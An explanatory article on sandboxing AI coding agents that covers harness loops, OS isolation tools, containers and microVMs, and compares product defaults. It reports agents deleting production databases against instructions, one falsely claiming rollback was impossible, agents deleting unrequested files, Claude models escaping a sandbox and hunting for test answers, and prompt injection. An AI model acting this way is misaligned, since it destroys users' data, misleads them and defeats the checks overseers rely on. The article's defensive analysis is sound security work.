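# Sandboxing AI coding agents built on open-weight and closed-weight models

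## What a sandbox for a coding agent is and what it is meant to prevent

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands and file edits in a loop and reading the results. It can run a project's tests, install packages, rewrite files and send data over the network. On a developer's own computer, it does this with the developer's permissions unless something restricts it. One such restriction is a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) limits what a program can read, change or contact, regardless of what text the model produces.

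Sandboxing is older than coding agents. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes its usual purpose as running code from untrusted sources, such as games by unknown developers, with little risk to the rest of the machine. An agent is a harder case in one respect, because the model writes its commands as it works and nobody can inspect them before it starts.

### One task through the loop

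An agent consists mainly of a base model, which is the language model itself, and a harness, which is the program that passes the model the task, carries out its tool calls and applies permission rules. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenHands are harnesses, and many harnesses can use several base models. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that users can change the address to which Codex CLI sends its requests, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) therefore describes it as model-agnostic. The base model may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, or closed-weight, meaning that only the developer or licensed hosts hold the parameters and everyone else uses the model as a service.

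Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. In outline, following Bolin's account of Codex, this happens:

1. The harness combines the request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the current folder, and sends the whole to the model as a prompt.
2. The model produces output, which is either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a structured request to run the test suite.
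3. The harness reads the tool call and applies its permission rules. It may go ahead, refuse, or show a permission prompt, which is a request that the user approve the action first.
4. The operating system starts the command. Files change and network connections open at this step and at no earlier one.
5. The harness adds the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

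The sandbox acts at the fourth step. Before then there is only text, which the sandbox does not control. Krzyzanowski explains that a program can compute by itself, but to touch a file, a device, the network or another process it has to make a system call, a request to the operating system. Limits are enforced here because the operating system can refuse that request. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that the operating system launches each Codex command with reduced permissions. Every process that the command starts inherits them, so a test runner cannot escape the limits by starting a second program. By default, the command can read files almost anywhere on the host (the computer, with its files and credentials, on which the sandbox runs). It can write only in the workspace, the project folder that the agent may change, and it has no internet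 access unless the user turns it on.

This step is the same wherever the model runs. A closed-weight model produces its output on a provider's servers while the commands run on the developer's laptop. An open-weight model may run on the laptop too. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) includes both arrangements in its general architecture of agents. The paper studies a broader and looser class of assistants than coding agents, but its main analogy applies to coding agents too. The model takes the place of an untrusted user, and the harness takes the place of the operating system's kernel, which must enforce its rules whatever the user types.

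A sandbox protects only if every relevant effect passes through it. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex supplies. It does not cover tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for plugging outside services into an agent, so those tools have to supply their own limits. A developer who sandboxes the shell and then connects a database tool may therefore leave the agent's use of the database unrestricted.

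### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the risks by their source. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness, such as getting round an annoying check or running a destructive command the person doesn't understand. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. External attack includes conventional attacks on the software around the model and prompt injection, in which someone puts text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a project's README file, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the user's.

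A model can misbehave without anything like hostility. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies cases in which a user makes a harmless request and the agent does more than the user authorised. It defines an action as overeager if the request does not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and the action either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. In the paper's opening example, a user casually asks for a tidy-up of a folder holding two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agents tested deleted the backup. They would still have passed an ordinary test of coding ability, because they had completed the task.

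The example also shows a limit of sandboxing. A sandbox restricts which actions are technically possible, and this set is cruder than A, which exists mostly in the user's head. The agent can still take any action that the sandbox permits, even if the user did not authorise it. In the example, the backup was inside the folder that the agent needed to edit.

This category does not simply shrink as models become more capable. Anthropic reports that weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones make errors less often but find more unexpected ways to reach a goal. Its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

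Sorting harms by origin helps in finding the cause of a failure, but it matters much less for enforcing the sandbox's boundary. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can send it out, whether the cause is a careless user, a model overstepping its task or an attacker. Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that a perfectly aligned model can still carry out a dangerous action if the system around it allows one, and that an attacker who has taken over the model's output gains nothing if the system refuses the resulting command.

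### Supervising the agent or limiting it

There are two broad ways to reduce the danger. One is to supervise what the agent does. A person reads and approves each proposed action, or a second model screens the actions automatically. The other, which Anthropic calls containment, is to limit what the agent can do, through sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. Products usually combine the two. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox in Codex sets the technical boundary, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it.

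A simple formula shows what each approach changes:

expected harm = probability of failure × damage if it happens

The expected harm from a coding agent's failure is the probability of the failure multiplied by the damage it would do, where a failure is a harmful action that reaches the operating system. Training, instructing and supervising the model lower the probability. Containment reduces the damage, which Anthropic calls the "blast radius". If there are several kinds of failure, the total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each kind.

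Suppose an agent issues a destructive command once in 1,000 tasks, and each such command does $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $100 per task. Anthropic says that the automatic screening in Claude Code misses about 17% of overeager actions. If that rate held here, screening would cut the expected loss to $17. A boundary that limited the damage to $1,000 of repeated work would cut it to $1 on its own, or to 17 cents with screening.

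This arithmetic overstates how well both methods work. The miss rate counts actions regardless of the damage they do, so the 17% that get through may include the expensive ones. The $1,000 figure is right only if everything valuable lies outside the boundary. The factors also affect each other. Anthropic observes that a tight boundary lets users relax their oversight, which is much of its appeal, but with less oversight, more failures reach whatever the boundary still exposes.

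It is important to limit the damage a failure could do, partly because the chance of failure never reaches zero. Models are probabilistic, so training and instructions shape only what an agent tends to do, and people who face many permission prompts in a row pay less attention to each one. Anthropic also believes that better safeguards have made failures rarer, but that growing capability and wider access have increased the damage a failure could do.

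### Confinement and least privilege

Computer scientists worked on both halves of this problem in the 1970s, when several users commonly shared one machine. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data can be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. He called this the confinement problem. He proposed that a confined program may call other programs if each is either trusted or itself confined. Total isolation, which forbids all such calls, would also solve the problem, but he considered it impractical. The inherited limits in Codex's sandbox follow the same logic as Lampson's proposal.

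He noted that confinement is a constraint someone can impose on a program when it runs, rather than an intrinsic property of the program, so a sandbox can hold a model whose behaviour nobody can certify in advance. He also listed ways data might still get out, including legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, into which a program could encode a few bits of the customer's data. An agent with a closed-weight model has a much wider channel of this kind, because the harness must send the provider whatever file contents the model is to work on.

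Lampson wrote about leakage, but accidental destruction falls more naturally under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Its main effect, they wrote, is that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", which is the second factor of the formula. They also recommended that systems refuse access by default and grant it only where there is a reason. An allowlist does this by listing the permitted destinations or actions and refusing everything else.

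An agent that runs with all of its user's permissions violates the principle of least privilege. This is hard to fix because someone has to know what the job requires. Wiesen's team considered AppContainer, a Windows sandbox for applications whose needs are clear from the start, but rejected it because an agent may need shells, package managers, build tools and any other program the work calls for. In practice, a sandbox for an agent grants enough permissions for a type of work, which is more than any single task uses.

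### Two deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which hosts both the agent and the applications made with it. SaaStr later recounted that after nine days the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then incorrectly stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agent also produced an apology saying it had panicked, but the apology is poor evidence of what caused the deletion because it is also generated text.

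A sandbox on Lemkin's computer would have changed nothing, because the work took place on Replit's platform. A sandbox around the agent there would also have struggled to prevent the deletion. The application used one database for both development and live customers, and the agent normally had access to it. Blocking that connection would have blocked the development work. Replit's main fix was to split the database in two. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, and the published application uses a separate one for live data. The agent can still delete the development database, but customers do not depend on it.

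The second case came closer to something a local sandbox could have stopped. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and vehicles. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor harness deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held live data at Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

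Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete volumes. He blames Railway for not offering a narrower kind. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the token creation steps did not make the choice obvious. Either way, the token carried far more privilege than its job required. Cursor's standing instructions had told the model not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but Crane describes such instructions as "advisory, not enforcing".

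A local sandbox could have helped if it had stopped the agent from reading the file with the token. By default, Codex lets commands read almost everything, though OpenAI's documentation describes a setting that makes chosen files unreadable. Limits on writing would not have helped, since the agent changed nothing important on the local disk. Blocking network access would have stopped the request to Railway, but a job on a staging environment hosted at Railway may well have needed that connection. An allowlist that admitted Railway's address for the job would also have admitted the deletion. Once the agent had a valid token and could reach the server, the sandbox could not prevent the deletion, and Railway processed the request as it would have one from any authenticated script.

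Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting harm was the outage and the days of reconstruction, less than Crane feared when writing the day after. Railway has since added a safeguard on its side of the connection. Its programming interface now delays each deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it, as the dashboard for human customers already did.

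## Limiting the files and processes that commands can touch

The PocketOS agent found its access token by reading a file unrelated to its job. The harness gives the operating system a file policy with each command, and that policy determines whether the sandbox prevents such a read or a damaging write. The best-known harnesses restrict writing far more tightly than reading, and some apply no file policy until the user turns one on.

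### One command under a policy

Suppose the model asks to run a project's tests, and a setup script among them tries to add a line to `.bashrc`, a file in the user's home folder that the shell executes whenever it starts. With a sandbox on, the harness handles the command roughly like this:

1. The harness builds a policy from its settings. The policy lists the folders where the command may write, the paths inside them that stay read-only, and any locations that the command may not read.
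2. The harness starts the command through an operating-system facility that applies the policy first, so the limits hold before any of the command's own code runs.
3. The test runner starts other programs, including the setup script. They inherit the limits and cannot lift them.
4. The script asks to open `.bashrc` for writing. The kernel finds that the path lies outside the writable folders and returns an error.
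5. The script prints the error or crashes, and the model reads the output on its next turn.

When a sandbox blocks a command, the error usually looks like an ordinary fault, such as "Operation not permitted" on macOS or "Read-only file system" on Linux, so the model has to infer that the sandbox caused it. It may then write to the workspace instead, or ask for an exception, which in Claude Code can mean asking to rerun the command outside the sandbox, unless the user has disabled that option. Weaker models may do neither. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) reports that small models sometimes kept retrying a command that the sandbox had refused, and recommends telling the model in its instructions that it is running in a sandbox.

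Anthropic suggests that users test the sandbox boundary by asking Claude to create a file in the home folder, which should fail. Typing the file-creation command directly at Claude Code's prompt is not a reliable test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp

macOS has a built-in sandboxing framework called Seatbelt. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex passes each command to the system program `sandbox-exec` with a profile that describes what the command may do. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's harness, can use Seatbelt too.

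On Linux, harnesses combine several tools, including bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own view of the file tree. It relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process a private version of something that processes normally share. Within this view, bubblewrap can make the project folder writable and everything else read-only. To block writes to a file that does not exist yet, Claude Code's Linux sandbox puts an empty read-only placeholder at its path. If someone kills the session abruptly, the placeholder stays behind and can later stop Claude Code from saving its own settings.

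Landlock restricts access to files without changing the file tree. A process without administrator rights gives the kernel a set of path rules, which the kernel then enforces on that process and its descendants. Seccomp filters system calls by type, so it can forbid a whole class of operation. It is poorly suited to path rules because a program passes a file name as an address in memory, and another thread can change the text at that address after a filter has checked it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents that leaves path rules to Landlock for this reason and uses seccomp for operations that Landlock does not cover.

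In November 2025, Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block network calls. Codex now uses bubblewrap with seccomp and, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, keeps Landlock for compatibility. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

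Through these sockets, a sandboxed command may be able to bypass file rules by sending instructions to an unrestricted program. Docker, a program for running containers, accepts instructions over such a socket, and Anthropic warns that allowing access to it effectively gives a command access to the host. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, which programs use to control each other, because a command could use them to launch applications outside the sandbox.

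All of these mechanisms can also fail to start. For example, Ubuntu 24.04 by default prevents bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. If Claude Code cannot start its sandbox, it runs commands without one unless the user or an administrator has set it to exit. Codex refuses to run a command under a policy it cannot enforce. On an unattended machine, this difference can matter more than the details of the policy, because under Claude Code's default a single missing package can cause commands to run without a sandbox.

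### Default settings in four harnesses

For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses. The safety designs they found range from mini-SWE-agent's simple limits on cost and number of steps to Codex's combination of policy rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox for each of three operating systems. They call OpenCode, an open-source harness that developers can use with open-weight models, the most-starred dedicated coding agent. The table compares OpenCode with three harnesses from model developers. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the last two columns apply only after the user turns on the sandbox, and the Gemini CLI entries in those columns describe its default Seatbelt profile on macOS.

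| Harness | Sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | What commands can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Working folder, a temporary folder, folders the user adds | Almost the whole computer |
| Codex CLI | Yes | Workspace and temporary folders, except some protected paths | Almost the whole computer |
| Gemini CLI | No | Project folder | Most files |
| OpenCode | It has none | Wherever the user can | Whatever the user can |

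With its sandbox off, Claude Code still prompts the user before its file tools access files outside the starting folder. Anthropic notes that this is only a permission prompt, so an approved shell command can write anywhere the user can. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux layer, while Codex also has a native Windows sandbox.

The default Seatbelt profile in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, `permissive-open`, restricts writing but leaves reading and the network largely open. Google supplies five other profiles, two of which also restrict reading.

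OpenCode relies on permission rules instead of operating-system limits. The base rules in OpenCode's *Permissions* allow every action, including reading and editing files outside the project. The main exception is that OpenCode asks the user before its read tool opens files with names such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. A shell command can still delete one of these files without a prompt. The planning agent may not edit project files with the editing tool, but the base rules still allow it to run shell commands. OpenCode's *Security* describes the permission system as a convenience that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing, and recommends a Docker container for anyone who needs real isolation.

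Open-weight models do not require this choice. OpenHands also works with them, and its *Docker Sandbox* makes a container the default. OpenHands also has a mode without a container, which gives the agent the same file access as the user.

The rules for reading are loose because compilers, interpreters and package managers read libraries and settings from all over the disk, and a command that cannot find them fails. OpenAI publishes a stricter example profile that denies reading everywhere except the workspace and a minimal set of system folders. Claude Code has a setting that blocks commands from reading the home folder and other places where users keep files. Neither rule would have hidden the PocketOS token if it was inside the project folder. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so a user who keeps the default read policy has to name each one.

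### Tools outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The model's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages run in the harness itself, where only permission rules apply. Hooks (commands the user has set to run automatically at certain points) and MCP servers running on the user's machine have the user's full access.

If a user adds a credentials file to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths, a shell command that tries to print the file fails, but the built-in Read tool can still open it. A permission rule that denies reading the file blocks both, because Claude Code applies the rule to its Read tool and also copies it into the sandbox policy.

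Other harnesses put the sandbox boundary elsewhere. According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox covers its built-in file operations and the commands it starts. Connected apps, browser tools and MCP servers have separate controls. Gemini CLI can sandbox individual tools, including the one that writes files, or the entire process.

Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code harness inside a boundary if the user wants to cover every tool, not only the shell. But the boundary then has to allow everything the harness needs, including its login and, with a closed-weight model, a connection to the provider.

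A command can also write something inside the sandbox that takes effect outside it later. The version-control program Git can run scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as before a commit. If an agent could add one to the project's `.git` folder, the user's next commit would run it with the user's full permissions. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, blocks writes to that folder for this reason. Codex makes `.git` and two folders of agent settings read-only. Claude Code protects its own settings, shell startup files and editor settings in the project, but in `.git` it protects only the hooks and configuration.

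Claude Code's narrower rule for `.git` lets ordinary commits, which write to that folder, run inside the sandbox. Codex needs an exception for them, but its rule, unlike Claude Code's, also protects the project's stored history from accidental deletion.

No list of protected paths can cover everything that will run later. OpenAI warns that build steps, scripts and package-manager hooks may run outside the sandbox after the agent has changed them. Users often want the agent to edit these files, so the harness cannot make them all read-only. A user who wants protection has to inspect the agent's changes before running the changed files.

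### A deletion that the boundary permits

In the cleanup example by Qu and colleagues, all the harm occurs inside the writable area. The files there are two junk files (`scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`), two project files (`README.md` and `notes.txt`), and a backup, `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of a database address and an access key. A cautious agent would delete the junk files and ask about the rest, but Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

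Under a default write policy, the kernel would let the same command delete `.env.old`, because the file is in a writable folder and not on a protected path. It would allow the deletion of `scratch.tmp` for the same reason. OpenAI's definition of write access for Codex includes creating, renaming and deleting files. Separate permissions for deleting and editing would help little here, because the task requires deletion and a command could also destroy the password file by overwriting it.

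Turning on the sandbox can remove a safeguard. Qu and colleagues ran their tests with permission checks disabled, but in Claude Code's Manual mode a user would normally see a prompt before a shell deletion. With the sandbox on and set to auto-allow mode, commands that stay inside the boundary run without that prompt. Claude Code still sends deletions of critical paths through its normal permission checks, but an old backup in a project folder doesn't count as critical. For this failure, the sandbox may leave a user who would have read the prompt worse off.

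In Codex, a user could stop commands from deleting `.env.old` by adding a rule that makes that specific file read-only. Patterns are less reliable. One of OpenAI's example profiles denies access to files that match `*.env`, which would miss `.env.old` because the name doesn't end in `.env`. OpenCode's pattern `*.env.*` does match it, but that rule only applies to opening the file with the read tool. In every case, someone has to know beforehand which file matters, and a user who knew that could have moved the file or mentioned it in the request.

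OpenAI also recommends starting Codex in read-only mode in folders without version control. In that mode the agent would have to ask before deleting anything, so the user would again have to read a prompt and notice one important name in a list of five.

### Snapshots and rollback

If the sandbox cannot distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones, the next best option is to make deletions reversible. A simple way to do this is to commit work to git before the agent starts, but git restores only the files it tracks. Developers usually keep passwords out of git, so it probably could not restore a file like `.env.old`.

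Yan built a prototype that treats each command as a transaction, an operation that either completes or leaves no trace. A set of rules first sorts commands into three groups. Commands that only read run normally, commands on a list of destructive ones never run, and commands that may change files trigger a copy of the workspace. If such a command ends with an error, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise it keeps the changes and discards the copy. With S for the state of the files, C for the command and ΔC for the changes it makes, the rule is:

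new state = S + ΔC if C succeeds, or S if C fails

Yan tested the prototype 20 times in each of four categories. It ran all the read-only commands, blocked all the listed destructive ones, kept all the valid changes and rolled back all the failures. But 20 attempts per category is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, a true failure rate of about 14% would still produce a perfect run one time in twenty. The blocking result also applies only to commands that were already on the list.

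Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction. But installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of about 39%. For 1.8 seconds to be 14.5%, the baseline would have to be about 12.6 seconds, and Yan lists no such timing. Most of the delay came from copying a 250-megabyte workspace. At the same rate, a 5-gigabyte project would take about 36 seconds to copy before every command that might change a file. Yan notes that a file system with built-in snapshots could be faster, but the prototype used ordinary file copies.

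A larger problem is that the prototype treats a command as a failure only if it returns an error. Deleting `.env.old` returns no error, so the prototype would discard its copy and make the loss permanent. It can also undo a useful edit if the same command then runs tests that fail, although failing tests are a normal part of repairing software. The test model had only about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models developers use for coding. A stronger model would probably issue fewer malformed commands, which this design catches, so a larger share of its remaining harm would come from commands that run without error.

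A safer design keeps the old files until someone has decided whether to accept the changes. Sandlock can do this with copy-on-write, which stores changes in a separate area and leaves the originals alone. A supervisor process outside the sandbox intercepts file operations, puts new and changed files in that area, and shows the command a combined view of the originals and the changes. Afterwards, the program that started the command can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry-run mode previews the changes. In the cleanup example, a preview could show that the command would delete `.env.old`. Someone would still have to recognise the name, but they could do so before the file was lost.

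This kind of rollback only reverses changes to the local disk. Yan observes that a file snapshot cannot undo a request already sent over the network, and Sandlock does not capture network effects either. Neither approach would have stopped the deletion at Railway.

### What Sandlock costs and whom it trusts

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for a developer's own Linux machine, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. It needs no administrator rights and by default denies access to files outside the paths that the user grants, even those in the home folder. To start a command, Sandlock creates a new process, applies the Landlock rules and then the seccomp filter, and waits until the supervisor is ready before running the command's code.

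This adds about 5 milliseconds to each start, the median of 20 runs of a trivial command on a laptop-class processor. In total, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the command. Over 300 commands, Sandlock adds 1.5 seconds, while starting a fresh container each time adds more than a minute, although a harness can avoid most of that by keeping one container open. To test sustained work, Wang and Zheng ran the database Redis, which handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside, a difference within measurement noise.

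These figures are for Sandlock's default fixed rules, without copy-on-write. The default version of copy-on-write sends file operations through the supervisor, so a build that opens thousands of files could slow down noticeably, but Wang and Zheng give no timing for one. They found that Python, make, Node and the test program pytest ran without modification once they had granted access to the temporary folders the tools needed. All ten of their checks on the boundary also gave the expected result, but these were simple permitted and forbidden operations, such as reading outside the granted folders or exceeding a memory limit, so they are weak evidence of how Sandlock would handle a determined attempt to escape.

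In the threat model, a command may run code influenced by an attacker or process data the attacker controls, while the host's kernel, the supervisor and the harness are trusted. The model excludes kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as timing), attackers who already have high privileges on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's shared resources. Kernel flaws are the most important exclusion, because every command in this kind of sandbox makes its system calls to the same kernel that runs the rest of the computer. Wang and Zheng instead recommend a microVM (a small virtual machine) for hostile code from several customers on one machine.

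## Separating the sandbox from the host computer

Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines differ mainly in which kernel handles a command's system calls. That determines what has to fail before the command can reach the host.

### One system call in three environments

Suppose a test runner inside the sandbox opens a file.

In an ordinary Linux container, the host's kernel handles the request. The container has its own file tree, process list and network settings, but these are separate views that the same kernel maintains. The host stays safe if its kernel has no flaw that the command can trigger and nobody has weakened the container's settings. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined five sandbox products on one Linux server. They found that Daytona, which used ordinary containers, weakened their settings by starting them in Docker's privileged mode,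 which turns off Docker's default filter on system calls. The UK AI Security Institute found that language models could exploit weaknesses its researchers had deliberately placed in containers.

gVisor adds a program called the Sentry, which does the work of a kernel but runs as an ordinary process. Docker explains that the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own versions of Linux's file, memory and network functions. When it needs the host, for instance to read from the disk, it makes a restricted call to the host's kernel. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's setup, a filter limited the Sentry to 84 types of system call. The Sentry is therefore the component that has to hold. An attacker who took it over would still face the filter and then the host's kernel.

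A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the request. A program on the host, called a virtual machine monitor, simulates the hardware that the guest kernel uses. A command that takes full control of the guest kernel still has to exploit a flaw in the monitor, or in the host's hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines), to reach the host. Many agent sandboxes use a microVM, which leaves out most of the simulated hardware, so it starts faster and has fewer parts for an attacker to exploit.

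Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same two jobs 100 times in each product and counted the types of system call that reached the host's kernel. They also ran 28 checks for details of the host visible from inside the sandbox.

| Product | Isolation | Host call types, trivial command | Host call types, Python data script | Host details visible (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Ordinary container | 57 | 62 | 10 |
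| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33 | 41 | 2 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 22 | 25 | 0 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 5 | 8 | 1 |

The Daytona container exposed details of the host, including its kernel version, processor model and disk serial numbers. A low count of call types means less of the host's code is within reach, but that code may still have flaws. Maintenance matters too, and in May 2026 the self-hosted version of E2B defaulted to a release of its virtual machine monitor that it had not updated for 399 days. Nobody had published a vulnerability in the monitor that Microsandbox uses, but its developers did no public fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input), so the absence of published vulnerabilities is weak evidence that the monitor is secure.

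### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products. In claude.ai, the company's chat product, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. None of this code runs on the user's computer, so the container protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers apart. This limits the risk to the user's computer, but Claude cannot reach the user's files or keep its own after the session ends. Anthropic focused its security review on the parts it had built around gVisor, because skilled attackers had been testing gVisor itself for years.

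Claude Code's process sandbox runs on the developer's own kernel. It adds little delay and lets the agent use the tools already on the computer. Its protection depends on the security of that kernel and on the judgement of the user, who may approve a command that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic considers this workable for developers because they can usually understand a shell command.

Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's desktop, and Anthropic does not expect its users to judge shell commands. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, using Apple's virtualisation software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. Inside the virtual machine, the agent can see only the folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent gained administrator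 rights in the virtual machine. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately keeps minimal.

The virtual machine does not protect the selected folder from the agent. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-deletion mode would not suit a task that requires deletions, such as Qu and colleagues' cleanup example.

### Docker Sandboxes and the Kudelski comparison

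Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a microVM on the developer's computer. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can use administrator rights inside the microVM because the hypervisor is the boundary that protects the host. Each microVM also has its own copy of Docker Engine, the program that builds and runs containers, so an agent can start containers without access to the host's Docker. Adam Warski compared Docker Sandboxes with Sandcat, a container-based sandbox, and found that agents in Sandcat could not do this, since the privileges it requires would defeat the sandbox.

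A sandbox with its own kernel can still share files and services with the host. By default, Docker's `sbx run` command gives the agent write access to the current folder, and its changes, including any to Git hooks and build scripts, appear on the host immediately. Processes in the sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard. If the user has an SSH agent, a program that holds login keys, these processes can use it to authenticate but cannot read the keys.

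Docker's clone mode is stricter. It attaches the project read-only, and the agent works on a private Git copy inside the microVM. The agent's changes stay there until the user fetches them. In the cleanup example, the host's copy of `.env.old` would have survived, but the agent could still have read it because the read-only attachment includes files that Git does not track.

Amiet's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (2026), written for the security company Kudelski, compares Docker Sandboxes with nono, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Like Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox gives each sandbox its own kernel. nono relies on Seatbelt or Landlock, and OpenShell uses Landlock and seccomp, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026). With nono and OpenShell, the host's security therefore depends on the kernel that runs the agent's commands.

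It is harder to say how much protection a separate kernel adds. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, considers containers weaker than microVMs, but argues that the comparison with Seatbelt depends on the kind of attack and needs a separate study. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports a test of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, nono and two of TNG's own sandboxes, one of them container-based, against six types of attack. None blocked every attack, though all did better than no sandbox. The test project contained a file of access keys, and a stronger kernel boundary does not hide files already inside the workspace.

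### Where the agent's loop runs

With any of these boundaries, a developer also has to decide where to run the harness, and with it the agent's loop. The harness can run inside the sandbox with the commands, or run outside and send the commands in.

Running Claude Code inside a sandbox separated from the host computer also restricts the file tools, hooks and MCP servers that its built-in sandbox doesn't cover. Anthropic tells users to always run Claude Code this way if they turn off permission prompts.

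The first version of Cowork worked this way. Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user in the virtual machine, and no process outside the virtual machine could grant it an exception. In Claude Code, the harness decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead the harness to run a command outside the sandbox.

But if Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the loop failed too, making the product unusable. So Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails and help the user find the fault. Anthropic also moved locally installed MCP servers to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and prone to break when the virtual machine updated, and some needed to reach databases or other programs on the host.

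Anthropic says moving the loop out of the virtual machine had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network connections of any code the agent runs. This is a fair account of the code, but the loop also processes text from files and websites that an attacker may have written. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the loop could now reach the host directly, without first having to escape the virtual machine. The same is true of flaws in the MCP servers, which Anthropic now treats like any other software a user installs. Cowork also lost the guarantee that no outside process could make an exception.

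The case for keeping the loop outside the sandbox is stronger on a server. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally kept the harness, the session log and the agent's commands in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers could hardly investigate a stuck session, because the container often held user data. The container also held credentials, which an attacker could steal by injecting a prompt that got Claude to read its own environment.

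Anthropic's solution was to move the harness and the log out:

1. The harness reads the session log and queries the model without starting a container.
2. If the model asks to run code, the harness starts a container and sends it the command.
3. If the container fails, the harness returns an error to the model, which can try again in a new one.
4. If the harness fails, a replacement reads the log and continues from the last recorded event.

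The median wait for the first piece of a response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%, because sessions no longer waited for a container before they needed one. Containers did not start any faster, so a coding session that runs a command immediately would gain less.

OpenAI makes the same division in its toolkit for building agents. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but recommends keeping approvals, audit logs and recovery data outside the sandbox.

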